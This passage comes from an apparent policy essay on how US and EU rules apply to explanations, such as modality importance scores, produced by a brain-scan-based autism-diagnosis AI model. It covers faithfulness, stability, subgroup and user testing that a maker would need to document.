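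Printing MMGL's attention formula would clearly fail this standard, and a chart of its scores would probably fail it too. Suppose the model gives a child an 82% probability of autism, which falls to 55% when the child's connectivity data are replaced with data from comparable children. This occlusion result shows how different data change the prediction, which "fMRI 62%" does not do even if it is correct as a share. The occlusion result is still less helpful than the court's suggestion, because a family cannot tell what different connectivity data would mean for their child, whereas a different answer on a questionnaire would be easier to understand.

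The ruling may rarely apply to diagnosis. The right applies when a decision with legal or similarly significant effects is based solely on automated processing, and a doctor normally makes the diagnosis. In a 2023 ruling on SCHUFA, a German credit agency, the same court held that producing a score can itself be such a decision if another party relies heavily on it. The right might therefore apply if a doctor routinely adopted the model's output, although the court has not decided a case about diagnosis.

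### Requirements, recommendations and gaps

The table summarises the position in December 2026 for a model that diagnoses autism partly from brain scans.

| Question | United States | European Union |
|---|---|---|
| Must the maker show that the diagnoses are accurate? | Yes, by law | Yes, under the MDR |
| Must the device explain each result? | No. The international principles encourage it when the logic is available | Not in general. The GDPR requires it for some automated decisions |
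| Must users be able to interpret the output? | Yes, for autism diagnosis aids. The draft guidance recommends ways to test it | The AI Act will require it from August 2028 |
| Must an explanation be true? | The law forbids misleading labelling | The MDR forbids misleading claims |
| Must the maker test an explanation's validity? | The draft guidance recommends it | No specific rule on explanations |
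| Which method and what degree of faithfulness? | No rule | No rule |

The last row leaves makers a good deal of freedom. None of these rules favours attention weights over Shapley values or occlusion, or sets a minimum agreement between a score and its measured effect, so makers have to choose a standard and defend it.

### What a maker would have to document

A maker that calls a modality score an explanation would first need to state its intended use. The statement should be specific enough to test, such as "For this child, the chart estimates how much the model's log-odds of autism would change if each kind of data came from comparable children instead." "Shows the importance of each data type" is too vague. The document should also name the chart's intended readers and the decision it is meant to inform. The instructions should add that a high score for fMRI is neither the probability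 of autism nor evidence of its cause.

The next document would give the results of a faithfulness test that follows a protocol like the one described earlier, including the patients for whom the score failed. The company has to run this test on the version of the model it will sell. The FDA already asks makers to report differences between the tested and released versions. Retraining can change what a network relies on without changing its accuracy, so the company would have to test the score again after updating the model.

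The stability of the scores needs separate evidence. The FDA suggests measuring repeatability by the standard deviation of repeated results for the same patient and by the coefficient of variation, which is that deviation as a percentage of the average. If three scans of one child in a week gave connectivity scores of 0.50, 0.62 and 0.71, the average would be 0.61, the standard deviation about 0.11 and the coefficient of variation about 17%. A doctor should know about this variation, especially if the predicted probability hardly changed. Stability alone proves little, however. DeepASD's graph weights, for example, would be perfectly repeatable because they are fixed.

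The maker should repeat the faithfulness analysis by age, sex, ethnicity, clinical site and scanner, as the draft recommends for accuracy. A score might track the model well in boys and badly in girls, even if the diagnoses are equally accurate in both. ABIDE is too small to settle such questions, since its 871-person sample includes about 52 autistic females. If the highest score matched the largest measured effect in 80% of them, the 95% confidence interval would extend about 11 percentage points in either direction.

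User testing would have to cover comprehension and decisions. Clinicians could first explain in their own words what "fMRI 62%" means. Even if none of 30 clinicians mistook it for the probability of autism, the true rate of that mistake could still be about 10%. They would then do a decision experiment like the one outlined earlier. If families will also receive the chart, the maker should test it with them separately.

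If the score passes the faithfulness test but the maker skips the user test, the maker could justify calling the score an estimate of the model's behaviour, but not claiming that it helps doctors. If the score fails the faithfulness test, the maker can remove the chart and still seek authorisation, since neither the FDA nor the MDR requires such a chart.
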